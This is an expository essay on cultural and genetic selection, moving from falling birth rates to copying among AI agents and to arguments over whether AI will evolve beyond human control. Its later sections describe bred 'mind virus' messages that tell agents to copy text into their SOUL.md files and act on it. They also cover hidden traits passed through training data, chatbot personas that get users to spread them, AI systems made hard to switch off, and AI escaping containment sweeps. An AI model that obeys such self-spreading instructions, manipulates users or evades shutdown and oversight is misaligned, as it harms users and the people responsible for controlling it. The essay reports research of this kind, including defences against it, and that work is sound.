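### Can large families bring births back?

Tyler, who has discussed the future of falling birth rates with Blackmore, says she expects the population to settle at a balance between memes and genes. He thinks memes might succeed in what he calls their "mass sterilisation program". The main reason to doubt him is that large families contribute more people to the next generation, so if children take after their parents, average family size should rise again.

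Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, built this idea into the UN's projections, which had assumed that fertility in rich countries moves towards a fixed long-term level. The core of their method, as the Institute for Family Studies' *Will evolution undo the demographic transition* explains, is the breeder's equation,

*R* = *h*²*S*.

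Here *R* is the change in a trait's average over one generation. *S* is the parents' average, counting each parent once per child, minus the average of their whole generation. The heritability *h*² is the share of that difference that the children inherit.

Suppose that out of ten women, three have no children, two have one, three have two, one has three and one has four. That makes 15 children, or 1.5 per woman. The average child grows up in a family of 2.6 children, because larger families supply more of the children. The difference, *S*, is 1.1. If daughters inherited a fifth of it, the next generation would average about 1.7 children per woman.

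The result depends heavily on how closely daughters resemble their mothers. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* recounts early research on the British upper classes that found correlations of 0.04 to 0.21 between mothers' and daughters' fertility. If these figures replace *h*² and *S* stays at 1.1, average fertility would take about three generations to rise from 1.5 to 2.1 with a correlation of 0.21, and about fourteen with a correlation of 0.04. The calculation is the same whether the resemblance comes from genes or upbringing.

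It is also unclear whether the resemblance between parents' and children's family sizes is growing or shrinking. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, describe it as substantial and growing. In France, however, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that it was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s.

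Kolk and colleagues modelled the recovery as a cultural process. In their first model, children reliably inherit their parents' preference for a large or small family. Even if 80 per cent of people start with a preference for small families, large ones eventually become the norm. In the second model, inheritance is less exact and people keep inventing ways of life, some of which leave little room for children. Low fertility can then last, because new reasons to have few children arrive before selection has removed the old ones. A news report at the time, *Research trio suggest intergenerational fertility correlations could reverse low birthrates* (2014), concluded that births might well climb again after several generations. That follows only from the first model, and the second looks more like the modern world.

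A simpler obstacle is that some children leave the group. Suppose couples in a high-fertility group raise three children each, or 1.5 per parent, and 60 per cent of them stay. Each adult is then replaced by only 0.9 adult members, so the group shrinks even though its families are well above replacement. If those who leave have small families and their children never join, the whole population shrinks too. Women from large families would still have more children than women from small ones, so a survey would find the correlation that is supposed to guarantee recovery.

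Today's large families may not stay large either. Demographic and Health Surveys cover 48 mostly developing countries with about 60 per cent of the world's births. In 46 of them, women born more recently had fewer children by the age of 30. In the United States, religious women still have more children than others, but completed family size fell by about a fifth in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. Geruso and Spears looked for countries where the number of children women have over their lives had fallen to a low level and then recovered, and found none.

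### Nine generations

A recovery therefore seems to need groups that have large families and keep most of their children as members. Hanson's candidates are the Amish, the Mennonites and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews). In a 2024 talk quoted in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he said that the Amish and Mennonites were doubling every twenty years and would dominate in a few centuries. At that rate, which already accounts for people who leave, each adult is replaced by about 2.6 members per 28-year generation. If couples raised six children each, about 88 per cent of the children would have to stay.

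At that pace, a group of one million would grow to eight billion in 13 doublings, or 260 years. This is a long time for a community to keep its customs. A reader replying to the same post suggested that a much larger Amish population would change, and that liberal branches might split off and become the majority. A shortage of farmland could have a similar effect by pushing young people into towns and careers.

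A less extreme group gives a similar timescale. Suppose 1 per cent of the world belongs to a group in which couples have 2.5 children who stay, while everyone else has 1.5. The group then grows 1.67 times as fast per generation. To reach half the population it has to gain on the rest by a factor of 99, which takes

ln(99) / ln(1.67) ≈ 9 generations,

or about 270 years at thirty years each. By then the rest would have shrunk by about 92 per cent. Starting from 8.2 billion people, and ignoring the delay before low fertility reduces numbers, the world would have about 1.2 billion when the two sides were equal.

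This would be a recovery for genes, and some of Hanson's readers have asked why he calls it a problem when selection would be doing what he says it should. He replied that people value things about the present culture that its replacement would discard. The group would have grown because its members taught their children to have large families and to stay. Its genes, whatever they were, would have spread along with memes that pass mainly from parent to child, so it would be odd to call the outcome a victory of genes over culture.

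Machines could change the outcome long before then. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing by replacing the missing people, but he doubted that it would arrive within the 50 to 100 years he thinks remain before a shrinking population halts innovation. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* judged this too pessimistic, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Even on Hanson's timescale, the group that started at 1 per cent would have reached only about 2 per cent after 50 years and 5 per cent after 100. If machines filled the vacant jobs, low birth rates would harm the economy less, and governments would have less reason to try to raise them.

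## What has been observed of copying among AI agents

When Blackmore proposed temes, she had few good examples of information that machines copied, varied and selected without human help. Researchers can now look for examples among AI *agents*, programs that use language models to carry out tasks over many steps, often reading and writing files and web pages. Agents increasingly read what other agents have written, and some of these exchanges have left detailed records.

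### Copying on a public wiki

In June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on timed research questions left notes for one another on a small public wiki. An agent typically worked for about two hours and remembered nothing afterwards, so information could reach later agents only through the wiki. The wiki kept every version of every page, and De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) used this record in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* to compare what each agent wrote with what it could have seen just before. They analysed 5,929 edits from the 1,201 usernames used to edit at least one page about the test questions.

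Agents had only a list of recent edits to guide them in choosing a page to write on. When a page filled a fifth of the last 100 lines, agents chose it about a fifth of the time. A page's number of earlier visitors mattered much less than its visibility on the list. A page with ten lines on the list was about eight times as likely to attract an agent as a page with one line and a similar number of earlier visitors. When pages were equally visible, one with fifty earlier visitors was hardly more likely to attract an agent than one with a few.

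The agents also had to pick usernames, which they built from pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". They used 4,128 pieces in all, but only 256 different ones. If a fifth of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers put "Scout" in theirs. Pieces became popular and faded within days, and nothing seemed to distinguish the popular ones except that somebody had used them first.

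De Marzo and colleagues compared the names with a model of *neutral copying*, in which newcomers copy each variant in proportion to how often it is visible, with no preference for any of them. Each newcomer in the model builds a name from three pieces, each with a 93 per cent chance of being copied from the last thirty names and a 7 per cent chance of being new. The model produced 252 different pieces, and its most common piece appeared in 477 names, compared with 432 on the wiki. The researchers chose the 7 per cent to match these two figures, so it is better evidence for the model that the same setting also reproduced how many pieces were rare, fairly common and very common.

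Wording followed a similar rule. The researchers tracked 17 choices between two forms, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of a test. The chance that an agent wrote form A was roughly

*P* = *μ*A + (1 − *μ*A − *μ*B)*ρ*,

where *ρ* is A's share of the uses already on the page. The chance of writing A when the page contains only B is *μ*A, and the chance of writing B when it contains only A is *μ*B. This is Henrich and Boyd's equation for copying with errors, except that the two errors can differ in size. If agents wrote A 20 per cent of the time after seeing only B, and B 5 per cent of the time after seeing only A, the population would settle at 80 per cent A wherever it started. Sperber would call this attraction, because the agents alter what they copy towards forms that the underlying model already favours.

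The two errors added up to 28 per cent on average for habits such as capitalisation, but 9 per cent for terms that agents had coined on the wiki. At those rates, the effect of an early push towards one form would halve in about two rounds of copying for the habits and about seven for the coined terms. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first can steer such a population, especially with new terms, without access to the models.

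When the page in front of an agent and the wider list of recent edits favoured different forms, the agent used the page's form 72 per cent of the time. Each page therefore became fairly consistent, while conventions still differed between pages, much as they do between neighbouring groups in Henrich and Boyd's model.

### Inheritance without selection

On the wiki, agents did the copying and supplied the variation. A human moderator eventually deleted almost everything, but mostly after the agents had left. The record shows no selection. Under neutral copying, "Scout" becomes common by luck, and a different word would have done just as well. If so, the name pieces were not replicators, because nothing about them affected how often agents copied them.

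A good fit to a neutral model doesn't prove that there was no selection. Because 7 per cent of the pieces in each round are new, existing pieces lose about 7 per cent of their share per round on average. A piece that agents were 5 per cent more likely to copy than any other would therefore still tend to decline while it was rare. It would need an advantage of about 7.5 per cent to keep its share. Weak preferences could have existed without having much effect, and one week of edits would be unlikely to reveal them.

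Selection for usefulness would be more likely among the answers agents left for one another, since a wrong answer could make a later agent fail its test. The study covers pages, names and wording, but doesn't compare how right and wrong answers spread. De Marzo and colleagues add that one agent could use several names, and that they know what each agent could see but not what it read.

*Interactive Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds "clear evidence of memetic cultural transmission" in reports of another incident this year, in which agents shared a message board. It finds no sign that the agents had made complete copies of themselves. "Transmission" is a fair description of the wiki too, but the wiki record doesn't support the stronger claim of evolution by selection.

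### Votes without inheritance

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, looks like a better place to find selection because agents there vote on one another's posts, but *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents didn't measurably adapt their writing to the votes. The network had about 2.6 million registered agents at the time. The researchers divided each agent's posts into batches of ten and identified the most and least popular in each batch. If an agent learned from votes, its next ten posts would be more like the popular ones. The results looked much the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

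Li and colleagues also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later ones were no closer to that post in meaning or phrasing. New phrases kept appearing on the site and old ones disappearing, and no agent stayed influential for long.

The wiki study, where agents copied almost everything, measured something different from this one, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. De Marzo and colleagues looked at what an agent wrote while the source was in front of it, whereas Li and colleagues looked at what it wrote later and elsewhere. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), a study of language in Moltbook's communities, notes that agents there have no autobiographical memory and respond mainly to their standing instructions and the thread they are reading. Such an agent can copy a phrase closely and still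 be unchanged by it an hour later. Text is then passed on only through the page, and a popular post has descendants only if other agents keep seeing it.

Standing instructions last longer. Many Moltbook agents have a file called SOUL.md that describes the agent's character and goals, and the model reads it at the start of every session. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that behaviour on the site depends mostly on this file and hardly at all on social feedback. Some agents can edit the file themselves, so text that gets into it is much more likely to be passed on.

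It is also hard to know how much of Moltbook is the work of machines. People write the agents' first instructions, and De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, point out that nothing on the site prevents them from intervening later. The lobster-themed religion that the agents formed may therefore have been less spontaneous than it looks. De Marzo and Garcia think there is too much activity for people to direct every exchange. That is probably right, but a few people could still have started most of the trends. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from the agents' own, and later researchers cite it as evidence that people with bots were behind much of the apparently spontaneous behaviour.

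### What survives a hundred retellings

The wiki agents copied short names and phrases. Longer texts are a harder test of copying fidelity, because a language model usually puts them into its own words. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the telephone game. A fresh copy received a text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent, and its message went to another fresh copy. Each chain had 100 steps, and the researchers ran 100 chains for each text.

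One text was an invented 195-word news story about a plan to renovate three libraries. It contained 26 trackable details. On average, 8.8 of them, or 34 per cent, survived to the end, when the story was about 50 words long. The model quickly reduced the story to a form that it could pass on with little further change. Only about nine details remained after 20 steps, and then the losses almost stopped. If every step had lost the same fraction, the final count would imply a copying fidelity of 98.9 per cent per step, and about 21 details would have remained after 20 steps.

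The name of the city survived in every chain, while quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt mostly disappeared within three steps. For example, a councillor's warning that the budget was likely to rise could lose the word "likely" almost at once.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also started chains from ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, which ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 for assertiveness on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps all ten scored close to 4.4, and the variance between them had fallen by 98.5 per cent.

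This is close to what Sperber described, except that the model's training takes the place of features that human minds share. It also matches the unhelpful case in Henrich and Boyd's first model, where there is only one attractor. The model did all the copying and varying in these chains, and the design ruled out selection because every message had exactly one successor, however good or bad it was.

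The instruction to share only "the important parts" encourages agents to leave things out, and another model might have settled on a different tone. Still, agents routinely summarise things for one another, so many of their exchanges probably lose information in a similar way. It seems a message can survive a long series of agents only if something makes them copy it exactly.

### Messages that ask for copies

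In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to make such messages. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. In their first experiment, six agents shared a programming project. One had instructions to spread a belief and could only message the others. The other five each had programming tasks and a private memory file. At the end, the researchers told these five that they were about to lose their memory of the session and gave them a last chance to write down what mattered to them. An agent counted as infected only if its notes clearly argued for the belief.

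The beliefs ranged from concern for whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. In one run, agents that should have been working on a small set of programming tools began to design software for translating whale calls. The whale message and one about AI welfare spread among most of the models. The message about AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The infected agents rarely took harmful actions. The messages spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest.

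The experimenters scored each candidate message by how well it spread, kept the best, and had another language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite them for the next round. They usually ran nine rounds. The agents' reactions determined the scores, but the experimenters chose spread as the criterion, so the process was closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, even though a machine produced the variation.

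In a second experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory except what they had saved in files. Each newly infected agent went on to meet others. At first, many messages kept spreading but lost their meaning. The agents preserved the request to pass a message on better than they preserved its content. For example, a message about the dominance of the United States originally told agents that they owed their existence to American technology. Several meetings later, it reminded them that they depended on a certain kind of processor and the Linux operating system.

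The solution that emerged from the breeding procedure was to tell each agent to copy the text word for word, preferably into its SOUL.md file. In Blackmore's terms, the agents were now copying the instructions rather than the product.

With this method, the researchers bred four messages that asked agents to act, such as by creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, and all four spread steadily. About 88 per cent of the infected agents carried the message in SOUL.md, and they infected 55 per cent of the agents they met. The rest kept it in another file and infected only 17 per cent, mainly because they ignored it when they next woke up. Overall, about half of all meetings led to infection, so the number of carriers would grow if each one met more than two uninfected agents. This is the same condition as *β* > 1 for celibacy.

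These results depend heavily on the agents that host the messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the action messages even when the researchers put them in its instructions. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so capability alone doesn't explain resistance. Agents that had a task often passed nothing on because they were occupied with it.

A short paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas stopped the action messages almost completely. The researchers then tried to breed messages that could overcome the warning. They tested more than 150 on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none got past the first new agent. Warned agents sometimes even persuaded infected ones to delete the message. In Bull, Holland and Blackmore's model, genes had to evolve defences against fast memes, but here a programmer could protect a whole population with one edit. Defence is much easier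 than attack for now, though more sophisticated messages might get around the warning.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched Moltbook for mind viruses and found roughly 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that seemed to be attempts to start one. In the clearest case, seven bots posted at regular intervals, asking readers to post in a particular forum and repeat the request. Some agents obeyed, but the copies stopped when the bots did, because each copy led to fewer than one new copy on average. The lobster religion lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, perhaps because people had become interested in it.

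### Strains that the agents selected

One smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to natural selection. The researchers ran each of the four action messages through 20 generations of 20 meetings each. They erased everything except the SOUL.md file each time, to follow changes in a single text. Agents usually copied the message exactly but sometimes altered it, and only versions that new agents accepted went on to the next generation.

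All four messages lasted to the end. In two of them, altered versions appeared but soon died out. The other two accumulated changes. The researchers tested each final strain in 50 new meetings, and some infected more agents than the original had. One successful change credited the message to a named agent, which made it look more trustworthy. Another added a growing list of the agents who had carried it. A third softened an order to act immediately into a suggestion for agents that needed it.

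Here agents copied and varied the text, and selected it by accepting or refusing it. Nobody chose or requested the new wording. These strains were temes by Blackmore's definitions, and because they were digital text, they also meet the stricter definition that Winfield's robots failed to meet. This gives some experimental support to Blackmore's claim that information can evolve in this way, although with only 50 meetings per strain, small differences could be due to chance.

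The experimenters still did much to keep the process going. They had bred the original messages, and they arranged 20 new meetings per generation however few carriers were left. If only two agents were infected, each met ten new ones, so a strain that succeeded in one meeting out of ten could survive. If each agent met only five others, each carrier would infect an average of 0.5 agents, and the same strain would die out.

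These strains also didn't face ordinary competition for attention. When the researchers built a private imitation of Moltbook, they couldn't breed any message that spread beyond the first agent by persuasion alone. Other posts distracted the agents, which were more suspicious of strangers there and rewrote the message when they repeated it. The researchers had some success only after a conventional malicious program took over the copying.

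People also indirectly influence which strains succeed through the models they use. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) observe that AI systems increasingly filter human culture, while people select among AI systems by training them on human feedback and by preferring some products to others. If customers and companies favour models that refuse to pass on such messages, a strain that spread well through last year's agents may spread poorly through this year's.

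### Traits hidden in training data

Messages in a file last until somebody deletes the file, but a trait that a model acquires during training can affect everything the model does. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described one way this can happen, which they called *subliminal learning*. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes came to prefer cats too, even though the numbers didn't mention them.

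*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found that it varied. Preferences for politicians seemed to pass on more strongly than preferences for animals. The effect was much larger in Alibaba's Qwen than in Google's Gemma, and essentially absent in Mistral's Ministral. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a common training shortcut that adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If so, it may depend more on how companies train their models than on anything general about machine learning.

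The copies aren't always exact. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student can pick up both the teacher's trait and related ones. A trait can also appear in a different medium. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on number sequences, then used them to interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the teacher's favourite animal more often than before, though colours and styles did not carry over in this way.

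People may not see what they are copying, which matters for temes. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits could pass through accurate paraphrases of ordinary text without any keyword that revealed them, even when the text expressed the opposite preference. A company that checks its training data by reading it could therefore miss them. It might do better to examine the trained model, since Amjith and colleagues could identify the trait of nearly every student model from its internal numbers.

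In these experiments, researchers choose the trait, generate the data and decide which model to train on it, so they control selection even though they cannot see the trait being passed on. To count as a teme, a trait would have to make a model's output more likely to end up in the training data of later models, and then become more common over several generations. An experiment with one teacher model and one student model cannot show this because it covers only one round of copying.

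### People as copying machinery

In 2025 people did much of the copying. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) described chatbot personas that seemed to get their users to spread them. Most came from ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o, and shared an odd set of interests, especially spirals. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some also moved their personas to other companies' models, often at the chatbot's suggestion. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, the persona and its user began a larger project in about 30 per cent of cases. Users also replied to one another with text their chatbots had written, and one joked on Reddit that they were "being used as copy and paste bots".

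The chatbots wrote most of the text and so produced most of the variation, but people copied it from site to site. Selection depended both on users, who decided which prompts to try and which results to post, and on the model's training, which determined which prompts worked. By Blackmore's test these were memes, though machines helped a good deal. The similarity between personas is poor evidence of copying, because many users were talking to the same model and a prompt may only have evoked a character that the model could already play.

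A reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected to the comparison with parasites. Users who believed their chatbots were conscious may have thought they were helping beings in danger, which would make their behaviour misguided altruism. But the two descriptions are compatible, since a text can spread by arousing sympathy, whether or not it harms the people who feel it. Lopez thought that most cases were parasitic, but that psychosis was the exception and many users came to no overall harm.

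One prediction of the parasite view, from the follow-up post *Persona Parasitology*, is that prompts that lead to more reposting should become more common even if they are worse for the people who repost them. To test this, researchers would have to trace which posts descended from which prompts, count the successors of each, and find out how the users fared. They would also need to separate copied personas from those that the same model produced independently. If the prediction held, the users' sympathy would help the text spread, but the text would still depend on people who could lose interest or change their minds.

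## Whether humans or open competition would select among machines

In the experiments on self-spreading messages, agents decided which messages to keep, but researchers arranged the meetings. People similarly shape selection among AI systems, because companies decide which models to train, release and withdraw. Whether this selection favours what people want depends on how freely companies can choose, and on whether AI systems will one day spread without anyone choosing them.

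### Competition between firms and armies

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Many different systems exist, new ones resemble older ones, and some spread more than others. Heredity looks like the weakest condition, since companies often train a new model from scratch. Hendrycks replies that developers still reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked before, and that evolution requires only some resemblance between one version and the next.

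Hendrycks then asks which traits would spread among AI systems. In his example, companies give AI agents open-ended tasks along with limits such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company tells its agents only not to get caught. Those agents have more options and make more money, so rivals copy the company or lose business to it. Systems that are hard to switch off also tend to last. A company with two equally good systems can easily drop one that stands alone, but not one its daily operations depend on. Hendrycks expects governments and armies to face the same pressure, because those that refuse to let AI make decisions will lose to those that allow it.

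None of this requires an AI to want anything. Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, which is close to Dawkins's usage. He counts an AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless as selfish, even if it has no idea what a human is. This definition is broad enough to include a power loom. It is easy to show that such systems spread, but much harder to show that the successful ones will deceive people and seek power, which is what worries him.

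In an appendix, Hendrycks answers the objection that people, rather than nature, select AI systems. He argues that the people in charge mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". A developer who selects for unselfish systems can't stop others from selling selfish ones. Once a society depends on a system, it may be too late to replace it, just as nobody could now shut down the internet and build a more secure one.

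### Degrees of natural selection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish machines follow. They point out that the conditions are a minimum, which very different processes can meet. Godfrey-Smith developed a way to compare such processes in a 2009 book. He places each evolving population in a *Darwinian space*, whose dimensions measure how closely it resembles the clearest cases of natural selection. Four of the features that Boudry and Friederich discuss separate AI from wild animals:

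| | Wild animals | Dog breeds | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of copying | High, with occasional mutations | High, with occasional mutations | Almost perfect for files, but engineers redesign each new version |
| Effect of a small change | Usually small | Usually small | Unpredictable, and engineers often make large changes |
| Mixing between lineages | Rare | Breeders cross lines on purpose | Common, since companies borrow from one another |
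| Foresight | None | Breeders choose which dogs mate | Engineers plan changes and choose what to release |

The second row concerns the *fitness landscape*, an imaginary map on which similar designs lie close together and height represents reproductive success. A population can climb a smooth landscape in small steps because a slightly better design is usually nearby, but on a rugged one, most small steps lead to a much less successful design. Engineers who understand the landscape well enough can jump to a distant peak, as aircraft designers do using the laws of aerodynamics.

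Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. It affects both which variants appear and which survive, and they think its effect on survival matters more. Even if all variation were random, people could still decide what to keep.

The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change that Hendrycks also relies on, shows how the two effects combine. Let *z* be a system's score for some trait and *w* the number of successors it leaves, with an average of one. The average score then changes in each generation by

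Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

The first term, the covariance, measures selection and is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second is the average difference between a system and its successors, including whatever engineers change on purpose. Suppose that half of all AI systems score 2 for how hard they are to switch off and leave 0.8 successors each, while the other half score 4 and leave 1.2. Selection alone would raise the average score from 3 to 3.2. If engineers also lower the score of each new version by 0.5, the average falls to 2.7, but if they notice only part of the problem and lower it by 0.1, the average rises to 3.1.

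Hendrycks could therefore be right about which systems competition favours but wrong about where AI is heading, which depends on how well developers can detect and remove what they don't want.

### Dogs and airlines

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if its line has escaped that control. House cats are a borderline case, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI models much more clearly domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, exists because OpenAI chose to develop it, not because GPT-4 survived competition and reproduced.

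Dogs vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of puppies, so dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as evolution in the wild does. Yet it has made many breeds meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development meets the broad definition, which includes dog breeding, and then predicts results typical only of blind selection. The criticism seems right, but Hendrycks also claims that competition leaves developers little real choice, and his prediction depends on that separate claim.

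Breeders' taste is enough to explain a cocker spaniel's floppy ears, without saying that the dog's genes use the ears to manipulate breeders. Boudry and Friederich think that treating a replicator as selfish is useful mainly when nobody is doing the choosing. If so, customers' preferences explain a piece of software's success better than Blackmore's talk of selfish temes does, at least for now.

Domesticated does not mean safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal machines while controlling every step of their reproduction.

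Markets are a harder case, because many people can each choose sensibly and still produce a result that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond to this concern with the history of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly through regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's poor security, and the costly settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

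These examples show that competition rewards whatever the rules make profitable. Suppose an agent that breaks the law saves its owner $20,000 a month and has a 1 per cent chance each month of causing a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $10,000 a month, so careless firms earn more on average than careful ones. If inspectors catch 3 per cent of such agents each month, the expected fine rises to $30,000 and the agent loses its owner money on average. People set both the fine and the number of inspectors. This is one reason to take seriously the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson's objection, in *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), to biological metaphors for systems that people build. She argues that engineering brings a kind of responsibility that evolution does not.

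Aviation may be too encouraging a comparison, though. A plane crash is hard to hide, and investigators can usually find out why it happened. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor or an aeroplane, and that its makers often can't explain what it does. They answer that for most of history breeders didn't understand heredity, and that this did not make their selection blind. But they add that some breeders ended up with poisonous potatoes. Their answer is a good response to the claim that opaque systems must become selfish, but it does little to address the worry that developers will select something harmful by mistake.

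### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed the dispute in the journal *PNAS*. They wrote about *evolvable AI*, systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve by Darwinian means. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a *breeder scenario*, in which people define success and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem scenario*, in which selection arises from open competition and control erodes.

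The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes Tierra, a digital ecosystem that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. Small self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray gave them no other goal. Parasites soon evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. The neighbours became resistant, and parasites of the parasites appeared. Cooperative programs emerged later, followed by cheats that exploited them. Nobody had specified these behaviours, and none of the programs was intelligent. Tierra is good evidence of what open competition among replicators does, but not of how close today's AI is to such competition.

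Müller and his co-authors think some current methods are moving that way. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, tests it and keeps it if it looks useful. Over time the agents also get better at improving agents. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that people chose the tests, two collections of programming problems, and that the scores largely determine which agents have successors. He is right about this system. Like the procedure that bred the mind viruses, it is a breeder scenario in which a machine carries out most of the steps.

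A more serious argument is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, while farmers selected for traits that don't help an animal escape, such as milk in cows and wool in sheep. Livestock became easier to manage, but *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that selecting for cognitive ability makes AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping their control. Boudry answers that programmers have spent decades selecting chess programs for greater ability. The programs now easily beat every grandmaster, and they are no harder to control.

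Chess programs show that a machine can be skilled without having a drive to escape, but they are only good at chess. An agent that can write software and persuade people has skills it could use to escape, whether because of an evolved drive or a badly worded instruction.

The two sides also disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and share. Müller and his co-authors say that selection among these models looks more like ecology than husbandry. A company may select for docility, but platforms that use the model may select for engagement or for getting past filters, and adversaries for usefulness in attacks. Boudry replies that having many breeders doesn't make selection blind. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops without a central plan, and their different tastes led to different varieties. He says that selection can still cause harm, as it did when tobacco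 companies designed addictive cigarettes, but that the harm comes from human aims.

That is correct, but the comparison with dogs was reassuring because people select for obedience, and here many of them don't. The variety of tastes helps only where tastes differ. If most platforms want users to stay online longer, their separate choices will select for the same thing.

### When containment selects for escape

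Attempts to wipe out an evolving population can make the survivors harder to remove, as with bacteria and antibiotics. Suppose AI programs are copying themselves across the internet and each security sweep deletes 99 per cent of them. One copy in 10,000 has an inherited change that gives it a 50 per cent chance of surviving a sweep. If the population regrows to its former size between sweeps, the resistant type makes up 0.5 per cent of it after the first sweep, 20 per cent after the second and 93 per cent after the third. Only a sweep that deleted every copy would prevent this.

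Boudry accepts the point, and he expects that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them. He doesn't think this would end the world. Computer viruses and security software have been in an arms race for decades without a true catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He notes that humans did hunt several large animals to extinction, but those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas people would have well-behaved AI working for them against feral AI.

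The comparison with parasites is more reassuring if feral programs would need people. As long as people make the chips and run the power stations, programs that wiped people out would not last long. If machines could do both jobs, the programs would be like a parasite with a second host species, and could survive without people.

In the Lotka-Volterra competition model, two replicators can coexist indefinitely if they overlap little in the resources they use. Szathmáry's institute says that an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival, because AI and people use some of the same resources. But some overlap is not enough to establish that conclusion.

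Feral populations also keep some traits from domestication. A reader of Boudry's essay remarked that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because humans chose their ancestors. Escaped AI might likewise keep many of the habits its developers trained into it. But *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that some domesticated organisms have returned to the wild, to people's great frustration, even though domestication can make them less able to thrive there. How long a tame habit lasted in AI would depend on whether it helped or hindered copying, and on how easily the system could change it.

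### Inheriting what is learned

AI could also evolve faster than anything in biology, because it can pass on what it learns. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models this effect, called *Lamarckian* inheritance, and distinguishes it from the weaker *Baldwin effect*. In the Baldwin effect, learning can help evolution along even though offspring inherit none of what their parents learned. For example, animals that can learn a useful trick survive, which gives genes that make the trick easier to learn time to spread.

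Suppose an agent becomes 10 per cent faster at its job during its working life. If its successors start from the original version, each has to learn the same lesson, and the tenth is no faster than the first. If the agent saves what it learned in a file that its successors receive, and each finds a further 10 per cent, the agents are about 2.6 times as fast after ten generations. Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming". Saved mistakes would also persist, as would the self-spreading messages that agents copied into their own instructions.

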